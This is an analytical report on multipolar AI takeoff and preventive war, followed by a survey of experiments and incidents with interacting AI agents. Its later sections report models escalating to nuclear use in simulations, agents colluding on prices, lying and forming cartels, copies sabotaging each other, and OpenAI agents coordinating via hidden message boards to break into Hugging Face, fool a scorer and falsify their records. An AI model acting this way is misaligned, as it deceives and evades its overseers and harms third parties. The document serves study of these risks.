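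"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), argues that rivals would have a motive to sabotage a state's AI project whether it went well or badly. A state that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone, while one that kept control could threaten its rivals' survival. The paper also argues that sabotage is relatively easy, and that MAIM therefore already describes the position of the leading AI powers. As a precedent for such thinking, it mentions that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States never did so, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so the case also shows that a state can consider preventive action and then accept the result it feared.

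In the two-period example, the threat of sabotage keeps *D* small. No state has to trust its rival's promises about how it will behave after a takeoff, because the threat keeps either state from getting that far ahead. A state also loses less by sabotaging its rival than by going to war, so a threat of sabotage is more believable than a threat of invasion.

Critics doubt that the threat would work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* considers it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. Striking the data centres might stop it, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over an activity that looks harmless. The paper cites Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's critique, "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work", and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who looked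 for changes that would let MAIM meet the conditions for deterrence.

A fast takeoff would give states less time to notice a rival's progress and respond. A software explosion would happen inside data centres that also run ordinary products, so outsiders might see little change at first. If a rival needed six weeks to notice that research had accelerated and three more to decide what to do, a two-month takeoff would already be over. To be sure of acting in time, states would have to attack on weaker evidence, and would sometimes attack projects that weren't bids for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clearly communicated steps of escalation, data centres far from cities, and enough openness for rivals to see what happens inside them. Those measures would reduce misunderstandings and casualties, but governments would have to agree on most of them before a takeoff began.

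Sabotage is even harder when several developers are at the front. If three American companies were weeks apart, disabling the first would only put the second in the lead, so China would have to disable all three. Successful sabotage also shifts the balance of power. If an attack sets a rival back by two months, the attacker gains two months on it, and the rival becomes the declining side and has its own reason to strike. Sabotage could therefore make a takeoff uneven even if growth was equal at first.

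### Would a nuclear power attack first?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives arguments for and against the view that states would go to war over superintelligence. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction, which makes them more likely to lose control of AI but less likely to start a war to prevent it. However, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, most likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. An AI race could also make the existing dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there.

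The Cuban case supports only part of this argument. The United States blockaded the island and threatened to attack, but the crisis ended in a bargain that removed the Soviet missiles. This episode is better evidence that a nuclear power will take large risks to coerce a rival than that it will attack one.

Governments' beliefs about the prize also matter. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If Chinese leaders took this literally, their estimate of *D* would be close to its maximum. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. It also notes that American rules have at times let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China, which isn't how a government in an all-out race would behave. But it warns that China could start racing if it came to believe that the United States was already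 racing.

It makes a similar objection to Aschenbrenner, who argued that a healthy American lead would leave time for safety work and then let Washington negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. His plan assumes that China would not launch a preventive war to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence. In terms of the two-period example, the lead he recommends is the shift in power that gives China a motive to attack.

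### Whether superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence

The size of *D* depends largely on nuclear weapons. If each state can still destroy the other after a takeoff, even a very large advantage in AI doesn't let the leader dictate terms. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries by other means but must still fear their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it no longer needs to fear those weapons. AI might create a monopoly by revealing the positions of submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by producing a missile defence that stops every missile.

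Fearon, in a 2025 essay cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubts that this would work. He argues that states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Brilliant ideas also have to go through procurement and production before they become weapons. AI could also help the defender by making some nuclear forces harder to destroy.

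Simple arithmetic supports him. If a state had 200 warheads and its enemy could destroy or intercept 98% of them, four would still get through. The enemy's leader would need strikes and defenses that worked almost perfectly, and would need to be confident in them without a realistic test. A takeoff of a few months leaves very little time to build and deploy the necessary sensors and interceptors.

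Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people can't yet conceive of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is fair, but it shows only that nobody can rule out superintelligence finding every submarine.

The uncertainty may itself be dangerous, because even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make states quicker to use their weapons in a crisis. A weaker state that was losing ground might also automate the decision to launch, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Fearon's argument is a good reason to think that the true *D* would be small between nuclear powers, but a small *D* would prevent a preventive attack only if the declining state believed it was small.

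More openness would sometimes help and sometimes do harm. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks that shared knowledge of the most advanced systems would probably make war less likely, but warns that a country could learn something that worried it more. If a state would attack whenever it expected a shift of more than 0.07, inspections would prevent a war if it feared a shift of 0.1 and learned that the real figure was 0.02, but would start one if it expected 0.05 and learned that the real figure was 0.2. Openness solves the problem of private information but not the commitment problem.

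Delaney considers credible commitments not to misuse superintelligence the most valuable remedy, but a very difficult one to achieve. A rising state could make its promise more believable by giving up part of its advantage, such as by sharing some of its AI systems or placing chips under joint control. If that reduced *D* from 0.2 to 0.05, its rival would no longer have a reason to attack. The rising state would still be stronger than before and would have avoided a war. But it has to make the concession early, while the rival can still attack, and it may doubt that the rival would.

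### Flash War

Two states could also go to war without either choosing to. Critch describes such a war in Flash War, a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Two countries develop AI to monitor foreign arsenals, each hoping that its system will deter the other. In one version, both set their systems to automatically annihilate the enemy and its allies if they perceive an attack. In the other, people watch the systems' outputs but have public orders to retaliate in the same way. One day a system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone.

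Neither country in the story is rising or declining, and neither thinks it would gain from fighting, so Fearon's theory doesn't explain the war. Critch attributes it to the practice of deterring threats with threats. A more reliable detector would make false alarms rarer, but the practice would still turn a false alarm into a catastrophe.

Reliability can still make a large difference. Suppose two countries each have a warning system with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each day. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then about 52%. If each country retaliated only when two independent sensors, each with that same false alarm rate, raised an alarm on the same day, the chance of a mistaken retaliation in a year would fall to less than 0.1%. The chance would be higher if the sensors shared a flaw. A long-range missile also takes time to arrive, however quickly a computer can decide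 to launch it, and a country whose weapons would survive a first strike could still retaliate after waiting to check whether the alarm was real.

Cyberattacks leave less time for checking. Rodriguez, who interviewed a specialist for a podcast, describes a "use it or lose it" pressure on militaries, which may not want to remove people from their decisions but fear an opponent whose machines react faster. Her guest compares the result to a stock market flash crash that humans have no way to pause. Such a conflict could set off a slower and more destructive one. For example, an automated cyberattack could accidentally damage a nuclear warning system, and the other side could mistake the damage for preparation for a first strike.

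Critch's essay led to a long argument over whether well-aligned AI would prevent such disasters. Christiano objected that the essay's stories mostly wouldn't happen if each AI reliably did what its own user wanted. He agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining, but he expected aligned AIs to face much the same coordination problems as people. Critch thought cooperation between AI systems needed more technical research of its own, though he didn't want it to replace alignment research.

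Other participants in the discussion argued about Flash War. One proposed a version in which leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that are mostly aligned but less competent at making them than they appear. The systems commit themselves to hair-trigger retaliation and sincerely advise their leaders that this is safe. Another participant found it implausible that leaders would irrevocably delegate so much to such poor forecasters, and argued that an AI trusted with nuclear weapons should be able to predict a catastrophe and warn its government, which would have every reason to listen. The reply was that leaders might wrongly infer competence in war from good results elsewhere. Once fighting had begun, they might also think that overriding a faster machine would put them at a disadvantage.

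Aligned and competent advisers would probably prevent most wars that neither side wants, but not necessarily a preventive war. When *wD* exceeds *p* + 2*c*, attacking is in the declining state's interest as its leaders see it, and a faithful adviser would tell them so. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger against Flash War than against a conflict caused by a real shift in power.

### Early commitments

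AI systems that negotiate for themselves, or with little supervision, could fail to reach agreement for the reasons Fearon gave. Jesse Clifton made this possibility the starting point of a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent large-scale suffering from advanced technology. An AI may be able to hide its abilities better than an army can, because copying software or moving it to other chips leaves little for a satellite to photograph. Its abilities might also change during a negotiation.

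The power to make binding commitments can cause conflict too. Kokotajlo called this the problem of commitment races. Suppose two AIs are dividing ten units of some resource. If neither makes a threat, each gets five. If only one irrevocably commits to fighting unless it gets eight, the other does best to accept two. If both make that commitment before either has seen the other's, they fight and both get nothing.

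| | B stays flexible | B commits to eight |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 5 each | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
| **A commits to eight** | A gets 8, B gets 2 | 0 each |

Each AI gains by committing if it thinks the other is less than 60% likely to commit. If the two are in identical positions and can't coordinate, each commits 60% of the time in equilibrium. Both then commit in 36% of cases, and the average loss is more than a third of the total value.

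Faster systems can make this worse. An AI that spends an hour studying its rival before choosing may find that the rival has already made its demand, so it has a reason to commit before it understands the situation. In a fast takeoff, several systems could become able to make such commitments within weeks of one another, before their developers had agreed on any rules for making them. Early commitments would also come from the least capable versions of each system.

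One proposed remedy is for an AI to revise its commitments, but only to what it would have promised at the start had it known of the possibilities it has since learned about. For example, an AI might have committed itself to demanding eight units because it had never considered that its rival might refuse to back down under any circumstances. On learning of this possibility, it would revise its demand and avoid the fight. However, a rival could pretend to be stubborn in order to trigger the revision.

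Clifton's agenda also discusses surrogate goals, which are meant to make threats less harmful. A developer could build an AI to care as much about some worthless token as about its data centre. A rival could then threaten the token instead, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody. This works only if the rival believes that the AI cares about the token, and if the new goal doesn't make the AI give in to threats more often.

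### How AI systems might keep the peace

Binding commitments can also remove the motive for preventive war. In the two-period example with *w* = 10, an immediate war is worth 5.4 to each side. If the two sides could commit to splitting everything equally in both periods, each would get 5.5. This payoff doesn't depend on *D*, because the rising side could no longer use its new strength to demand more.

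AI systems might be better at making such promises than governments are. An AI could in principle let a rival examine its code, or run as a copy on a computer both sides had checked, whereas nobody can inspect the minds of a government's leaders. Two AIs could also combine their goals in a single successor, as happens at the end of AI 2027's race scenario, so that neither original would be left to grow stronger than the other. Dividing territory, as the factory-building organisations in Critch's Flash Economy do, requires less trust, but each side still has to be able to defend its share.

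These methods face practical obstacles. Nobody can yet reliably read a large model's goals from its parameters. Even if that became possible, an AI could show its rival one system while running another elsewhere. Verification may also take longer than the takeoff. If two systems needed three months to check each other and one doubled in capability every two weeks, that system would have doubled more than six times before the check was finished.

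Human control also makes it harder for AI systems to make lasting agreements. If a company can retrain its AI overnight, the AI's promises are no more reliable than the company's. A developer could let its AI bind itself permanently, but would then be unable to correct the AI if something went wrong. The systems best able to make lasting agreements may therefore be those that have escaped their developers' control, and people have the least reason to trust those systems with such agreements.

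This is an argument for developers to settle the rules themselves, before their systems are capable enough to make commitments. They could agree to build separate systems that recognise the same procedures for resolving disputes, or they could build one system together. Either would be easier between two American companies than between an American and a Chinese one, though the companies would have to be sure competition law allowed it.

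### Whether several systems are safer than one

In arguing for a multipolar outcome, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein gave each AI a 10% chance of being aligned. With ten systems whose chances are independent, the probability that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, compared with 10% for a single dominant AI.

The expected share of aligned systems is 10% in both cases, however. A single system has a small chance of being aligned, while with ten there is a fairly good chance that at least one is. Having ten is therefore better if one friendly AI can protect people, for example by exposing the others' plans or by securing a share of resources for humanity. It is hardly any better if the other nine can overpower it. The chance that most of the ten are aligned is only about 0.015%.

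The comparison also depends on how good alignment methods are. If each system has a 90% chance of being aligned, extra systems add to the risk, as they did for the three finishers in a race, and all ten would be aligned only about 35% of the time. Having many systems is safer if one good system can protect everyone, but more dangerous if one bad system can do irreparable harm. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, because it depends on whether attack or defence is easier with technology that doesn't exist yet.

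Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has questioned whether the systems would differ much. Training an advanced model from scratch is expensive, so most of the AI systems in use during a takeoff might be copies or adapted versions of a few models, built with similar methods. They would then tend to be aligned or misaligned together. The next table shows how quickly this correlation reduces the benefit of having ten systems, each with a 10% chance of being aligned.

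| How the ten systems are related | Chance that at least one is aligned |
|---|---|
| All ten are independent | 65% |
| There is a 50% chance that all ten succeed or fail together, and otherwise they are independent | 38% |
| They come from three independent developers, and each developer's systems succeed or fail together | 27% |
| All ten always succeed or fail together | 10% |

The conditions for a fast multipolar takeoff make the developers' AI systems more likely to be similar. Followers stay close to a leader by copying it, which can pass on the leader's mistakes as well as its successes. If developers worked in complete isolation, their systems would probably differ more, but several of them would find it harder to keep pace with each other. Similarity can also help, because if one developer finds a reliable alignment method, the others can use it, and systems with similar goals have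 less to fight about.

In the discussion of his essay, Critch attributed more of the danger to multipolar outcomes. He estimated at least a 10% chance of human extinction this century through two or more societies gradually giving up control of their technology, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. These are one researcher's judgements from 2021, and the first estimate covers competition at any speed, including over decades.

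### Peace at human expense

Misaligned systems might also reach agreements with one another that leave people out. Fearon's reasoning explains why parties that can make binding commitments should be able to avoid war, but a bargain protects only those who take part in it. A party can usually insist on at least what it would get by fighting, so if people no longer had a realistic chance of defeating the AI systems, those systems could divide everything among themselves and leave people nothing.

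People would have more to bargain with at the beginning, when AI systems still depended on human workers for chips, electricity and repairs, and their developers could switch them off. As automation removed this dependence, humans would become the declining side. Suppose a misaligned AI had a 10% chance of defeating humanity now and would have a 90% chance in a year. Even with *w* = 1, the threshold for a preventive attack is 0.3, far below the shift of 0.8, so people would have a very strong reason to shut it down at once. The AI would have an equally strong reason to hide its goals until it was stronger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that each side might then want to strike first, even if both would have preferred to cooperate.

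Competition between several developers would make it harder to shut down a suspicious system early, because the company that did so would fall behind its rivals. It could also make hidden misalignment easier to discover, since a rival's AI might notice what the developer's own tests had missed, and the rival would gain by reporting it. That benefit depends on the systems not colluding, and two misaligned systems would have little reason to expose each other if each expected to do better by waiting. Researchers have begun to study collusion between AI systems in laboratory experiments.

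## Experiments and incidents with interacting AI agents

AI agents already interact in experiments and sometimes outside them, which provides some direct evidence of how they behave. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the possible failures into three kinds. Miscoordination occurs when agents that share a goal get in one another's way. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate even though all would gain from it. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as two pricing programs keeping prices high. Experiments have produced all three, while the best-documented incidents involve collusion between agents from a single developer.

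### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they would do, then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announcement.

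The percentages in the table are shares of each model's 14 appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself. The wins are against other models only.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
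| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times by accident, because the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one. Gemini chose it deliberately once. Claude never reached it, but zero cases in 14 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

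GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances without a deadline and in all of those with one. This is relevant to preventive attack, where a state also has limited time to act. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

The deadline also made past behaviour a poor guide. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the 19th. Gemini had noted GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out, and predicted a conventional attack. Claude also misled its opponents. At low levels of escalation, it did what it had announced 84% of the time, but once a crisis turned nuclear, most of its actions went further than its announcements. A government that judged a rival's AI by its conduct in calmer years could similarly underestimate how far it would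 escalate when a takeoff began.

Payne's setup may have encouraged escalation, because he gave one of the two states a leader with a high tolerance for risk and every game between the models produced a winner. He also had no human players for comparison. An earlier study that Payne describes, by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive. Rivera and colleagues reported escalation by several models in simpler scenarios the same year. The tendency persisted in Payne's tournament, which used models released a year or more later, though companies had replaced all three of them by the autumn of 2026.

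### Repeated dilemmas

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma to test cooperation. In each round, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. After every round, the match ends with probability *p*, which the players know.

Suppose the opponent cooperates until its partner defects and then defects forever. If *p* is the chance that the game ends after each round, and ignoring the experiment's limit of 30 rounds, a player that always cooperates can expect 3/*p* points, and one that always defects can expect 5 + (1 − *p*)/*p*. Cooperating earns more points if *p* is below 50%. At 10%, it earns 30 points, compared with 14 for defecting. At 75%, it earns 4, compared with about 5.3.

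Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven iterated prisoner's dilemma tournaments, in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions. The chance that a match would end after each round was set at 10%, 25% or 75%. Most of the players were classic fixed strategies, such as copying the opponent's last move. Players gained or lost copies in the next phase depending on how well they had done. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did very badly when the other players were hostile. Claude 3 Haiku, which took part only in the last tournament, was the most forgiving of the three companies' models but did better than OpenAI's model head to head.

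Payne sees parallels between these styles and the ones in his nuclear games. The comparison is fair for OpenAI's models, which mostly showed restraint in both until a deadline approached. It is much less convincing for Anthropic's, because the company's most forgiving player in 2025 was followed by a newer model that used tactical nuclear weapons more often than either rival. Both the games and the two models differ greatly, so a company's name is a weak guide to how its next system will behave in a new situation.

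Mixing models can also change the outcome. *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, published in October 2026, uses a collective-risk dilemma, a game in which members of a group may lose what they have if they contribute too little to a common fund. It reports a result of 100% for groups made up entirely of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but an average of 9% when Gemini shared the six seats with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen reached 23% with one Claude player and 100% with five. Raising the risk of loss from 10% to 90% moved the result for Gemini and Qwen only from 8% to 10%. A developer that tested its system only with copies of itself would not have seen these effects of mixing.

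### Bargaining

Models from different companies can be good at reaching deals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) paired GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max as buyers and sellers in a simulated supply chain, where each side had private information. Every pair captured more than 95% of the possible gains, not counting the cost of delay. So private information, which is one of Fearon's explanations for war, caused very little loss here.

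The models divided those gains much less evenly. Gemini took about 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller when it faced the other companies' models, while Qwen kept only 27% as a seller. Results against a copy were again misleading, since GPT-5.2 as a buyer got 38% against itself but 55% against the others. If companies or governments let their AI systems negotiate during a takeoff, the better negotiator could gain a lot without any threat of force. But a supply negotiation involves no shift in power, so this experiment doesn't test the commitment problem.

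The skill of more recent models also varies widely from one game to another. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) gives them Elo ratings, the system used in chess, for several games that include bargaining. In one ranking, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 995 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 811. In another, Fable 5.2 scored 907 and Carbon scored 0. The ratings measure how often a model wins and don't show how willing it is to fight.

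### Price collusion

Companies that sell the same product can all earn more by keeping prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the others. Since collusion is easier when each seller can predict the rest, identical models should be especially good at it. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of identical agents kept prices above the competitive level when they valued future profits highly. Differences between agents generally weakened this effect, but a difference in model size could strengthen it, since the larger model could set a high price and the smaller one follow.

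*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) examines who gains in a market that mixes different language models. Of the three models that colluded, the one that held the price up earned the least. The others charged a few cents less, and once the market had settled, the model holding the price up responded to new undercutting with a price cut only about one time in five. A developer that slowed down first in a race could be in a similar position if its rivals also slowed down, but by slightly less.

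Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight Claude agents, each told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed the channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Blocking communication between AI systems may therefore not prevent them from colluding.

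Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses. Anthropic traced the behaviour to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. When it left that training out for Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. A developer that trains its AI to negotiate harder could therefore also make it a more ruthless competitor without meaning to.

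### Conflicting instructions

Anthropic also tested conflict directly. For four hours, it had three copies of the same model rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies soon took one another's changes for deliberate obstruction. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out of the system and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

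How these fights ended depended on the model. In 120 runs per model, 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Agents reached a truce when they realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't simply hostile. They then removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

Even so, Mythos 5 sometimes locked the other agents out first and made peace afterwards, which worked because it could let them back in. In a takeoff, the equivalent of a lockout might be a cyberattack that destroyed a rival's models or set off a war, and an apology would not undo that. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can act forcefully more quickly.

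### Failures between agents with the same goal

Agents that agree on a goal can still coordinate badly. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 Claude agents to build a fantasy game together in 12 hours. Older models made conflicting changes and then abandoned many of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Every group produced a poor game. Naming one agent chief executive made little difference.

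Similar agents also tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. In an early version of the game project, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to one another adopted the same strategy and all defected at the same moment. In another experiment, agents competing for limited computing time sent 2.4 million requests in one run, and the system accepted only 117. If several developers took advice from similar models during a takeoff, the models could all recommend the same move at the same time, such as buying the same chips or abandoning a slowdown.

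### What these experiments can predict

Researchers can give different models the same instructions, repeat a situation many times and change one feature at a time, so experiments are good evidence of how particular models tend to behave in particular settings. But that behavior changes considerably with a deadline, a different partner or a few months of development. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 4.6 come from the same company and behaved very differently in the same conflict. Tendencies that vary that much between two current models are a poor basis for predicting what a far more capable system would do.

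A model that launches a missile in a simulation loses nothing, and it may treat the exercise as a game to win. Real systems would also act through companies and armies, whose staff could refuse. The experiments are therefore more useful for ruling out reassuring assumptions than for predicting what real systems would do. They show, for example, that models trained to be helpful don't always back down, and that agents can collude without being told to.

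### The Hugging Face incident

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, AI agents acted on real systems while taking a test. The most detailed account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

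OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which had mistakenly been made impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in an internal system they shared. On 8 July, one of them set up a message board there. More than 50 agents were using it within hours, and about 1,200 eventually used it.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI hadn't set up that check, but hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool the scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 took part. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it.

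The agents on the board developed a rough organisation. One agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments during its active periods, and others recruited agents for experiments that could ruin their own tasks but might help the group. METR judges that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, though coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

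The agents found a way to falsify parts of their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained such falsifications. The falsifications METR noticed were small tests, and the agents' stated reason was always to deceive the scorer, not people. But if rivals agreed to inspect one another's AI systems during a takeoff, records that the systems could alter would be poor evidence of compliance.

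METR's account is limited because OpenAI could remove non-public information, and METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the material and couldn't question the main model involved. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI reported that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI also conceded that earlier warning signs could have led it to respond sooner. The tests were unusual because, as Anderson notes, OpenAI had switched off monitoring and used models that refused fewer cyberattack requests.

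All of the agents belonged to one developer, though they ran on more than one model. Their interests hardly conflicted, since one agent's success didn't reduce another's score and many faced the same obstacle. The incident is therefore evidence that similar systems can coordinate against their developer's wishes, but it doesn't show what systems from rival developers would do if only one could succeed.

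### Why the agents joined

Many agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. METR found that they joined it because they thought the research would be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from other agents made them more likely to defer in this way.

The security company Check Point tested the influence of peers more directly. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes a single AI agent that needed a file from a folder it was forbidden to open. It could read messages from ten teammates, all written by the researchers. When no teammate changed its position on the rule, the agent opened the folder in 44% of runs. When eight did, it opened the folder in 98%. Direct arguments for breaking the rule instead lowered violations from 33% to between 9% and 17%.

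In more than 400 violations, the agent never gave its teammates as a reason, whereas some of OpenAI's agents openly mentioned their peers. Monitors that only read an agent's explanations could therefore miss influence from other agents. The test used one unnamed model in a scenario that the researchers had adjusted to leave it undecided, so the exact percentages probably won't apply to other models or scenarios.

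### Other incidents, and agents from different developers

In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documented about 18,000 posts by agents on the public internet, many of them on a small German wiki run by volunteers. The agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's, shared answers to research tasks and ways around their restrictions. The investigators believe these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face.

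Anthropic's agents have coordinated too. Anderson reports that during tests by AISI, copies of Mythos 5 communicated through public code repositories across runs that were supposed to be separate, and used accounts that other agents had created. Google and Meta have acknowledged that their models entered real computer systems without permission during tests, but Tom's Guide traces those cases to faulty test setups and mentions no cooperation with another company's agents.

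No public account from 2026 appears to describe a real incident in which agents from different developers worked together or attacked one another. Such an incident might be hard to recognise, since outsiders often can't tell which model an agent runs on. It could also happen easily, because an agent from any company could have read the German wiki and perhaps followed its advice.

### Where experiments and incidents agree

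The evidence from experiments and incidents is most consistent on collusion. The Claude agents in Anthropic's pricing game and the OpenAI agents in July began cooperating without being told to, and found indirect ways to do it when they had no approved channel. In both cases, what helped one agent could help the others. The experiments with mixed models suggest that collusion across developers would be harder to sustain, but *Who Leads and Who Collects* shows that different models can manage it, even when the gains are uneven.

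The two cases differ on miscoordination. Anthropic's large groups of agents struggled to build a simple game, while OpenAI's agents divided up research and kept a joint project going for days. Both the models and the type of work were different. Every OpenAI agent could use a finding about the scorer as soon as one posted it, whereas the parts of a game have to fit together. Automated AI research involves both kinds of work, so neither case is a reliable guide to how well a developer's agents would do it without close supervision.

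Conflict between agents is common in experiments but rare in the known incidents, probably because researchers deliberately gave the agents in experiments incompatible goals. But Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real use inspired its test of conflicting instructions, so such clashes are not limited to experiments. Agents from competing developers would have incompatible goals more often than the OpenAI agents did, especially if each developer told its agents to keep it ahead of the others.
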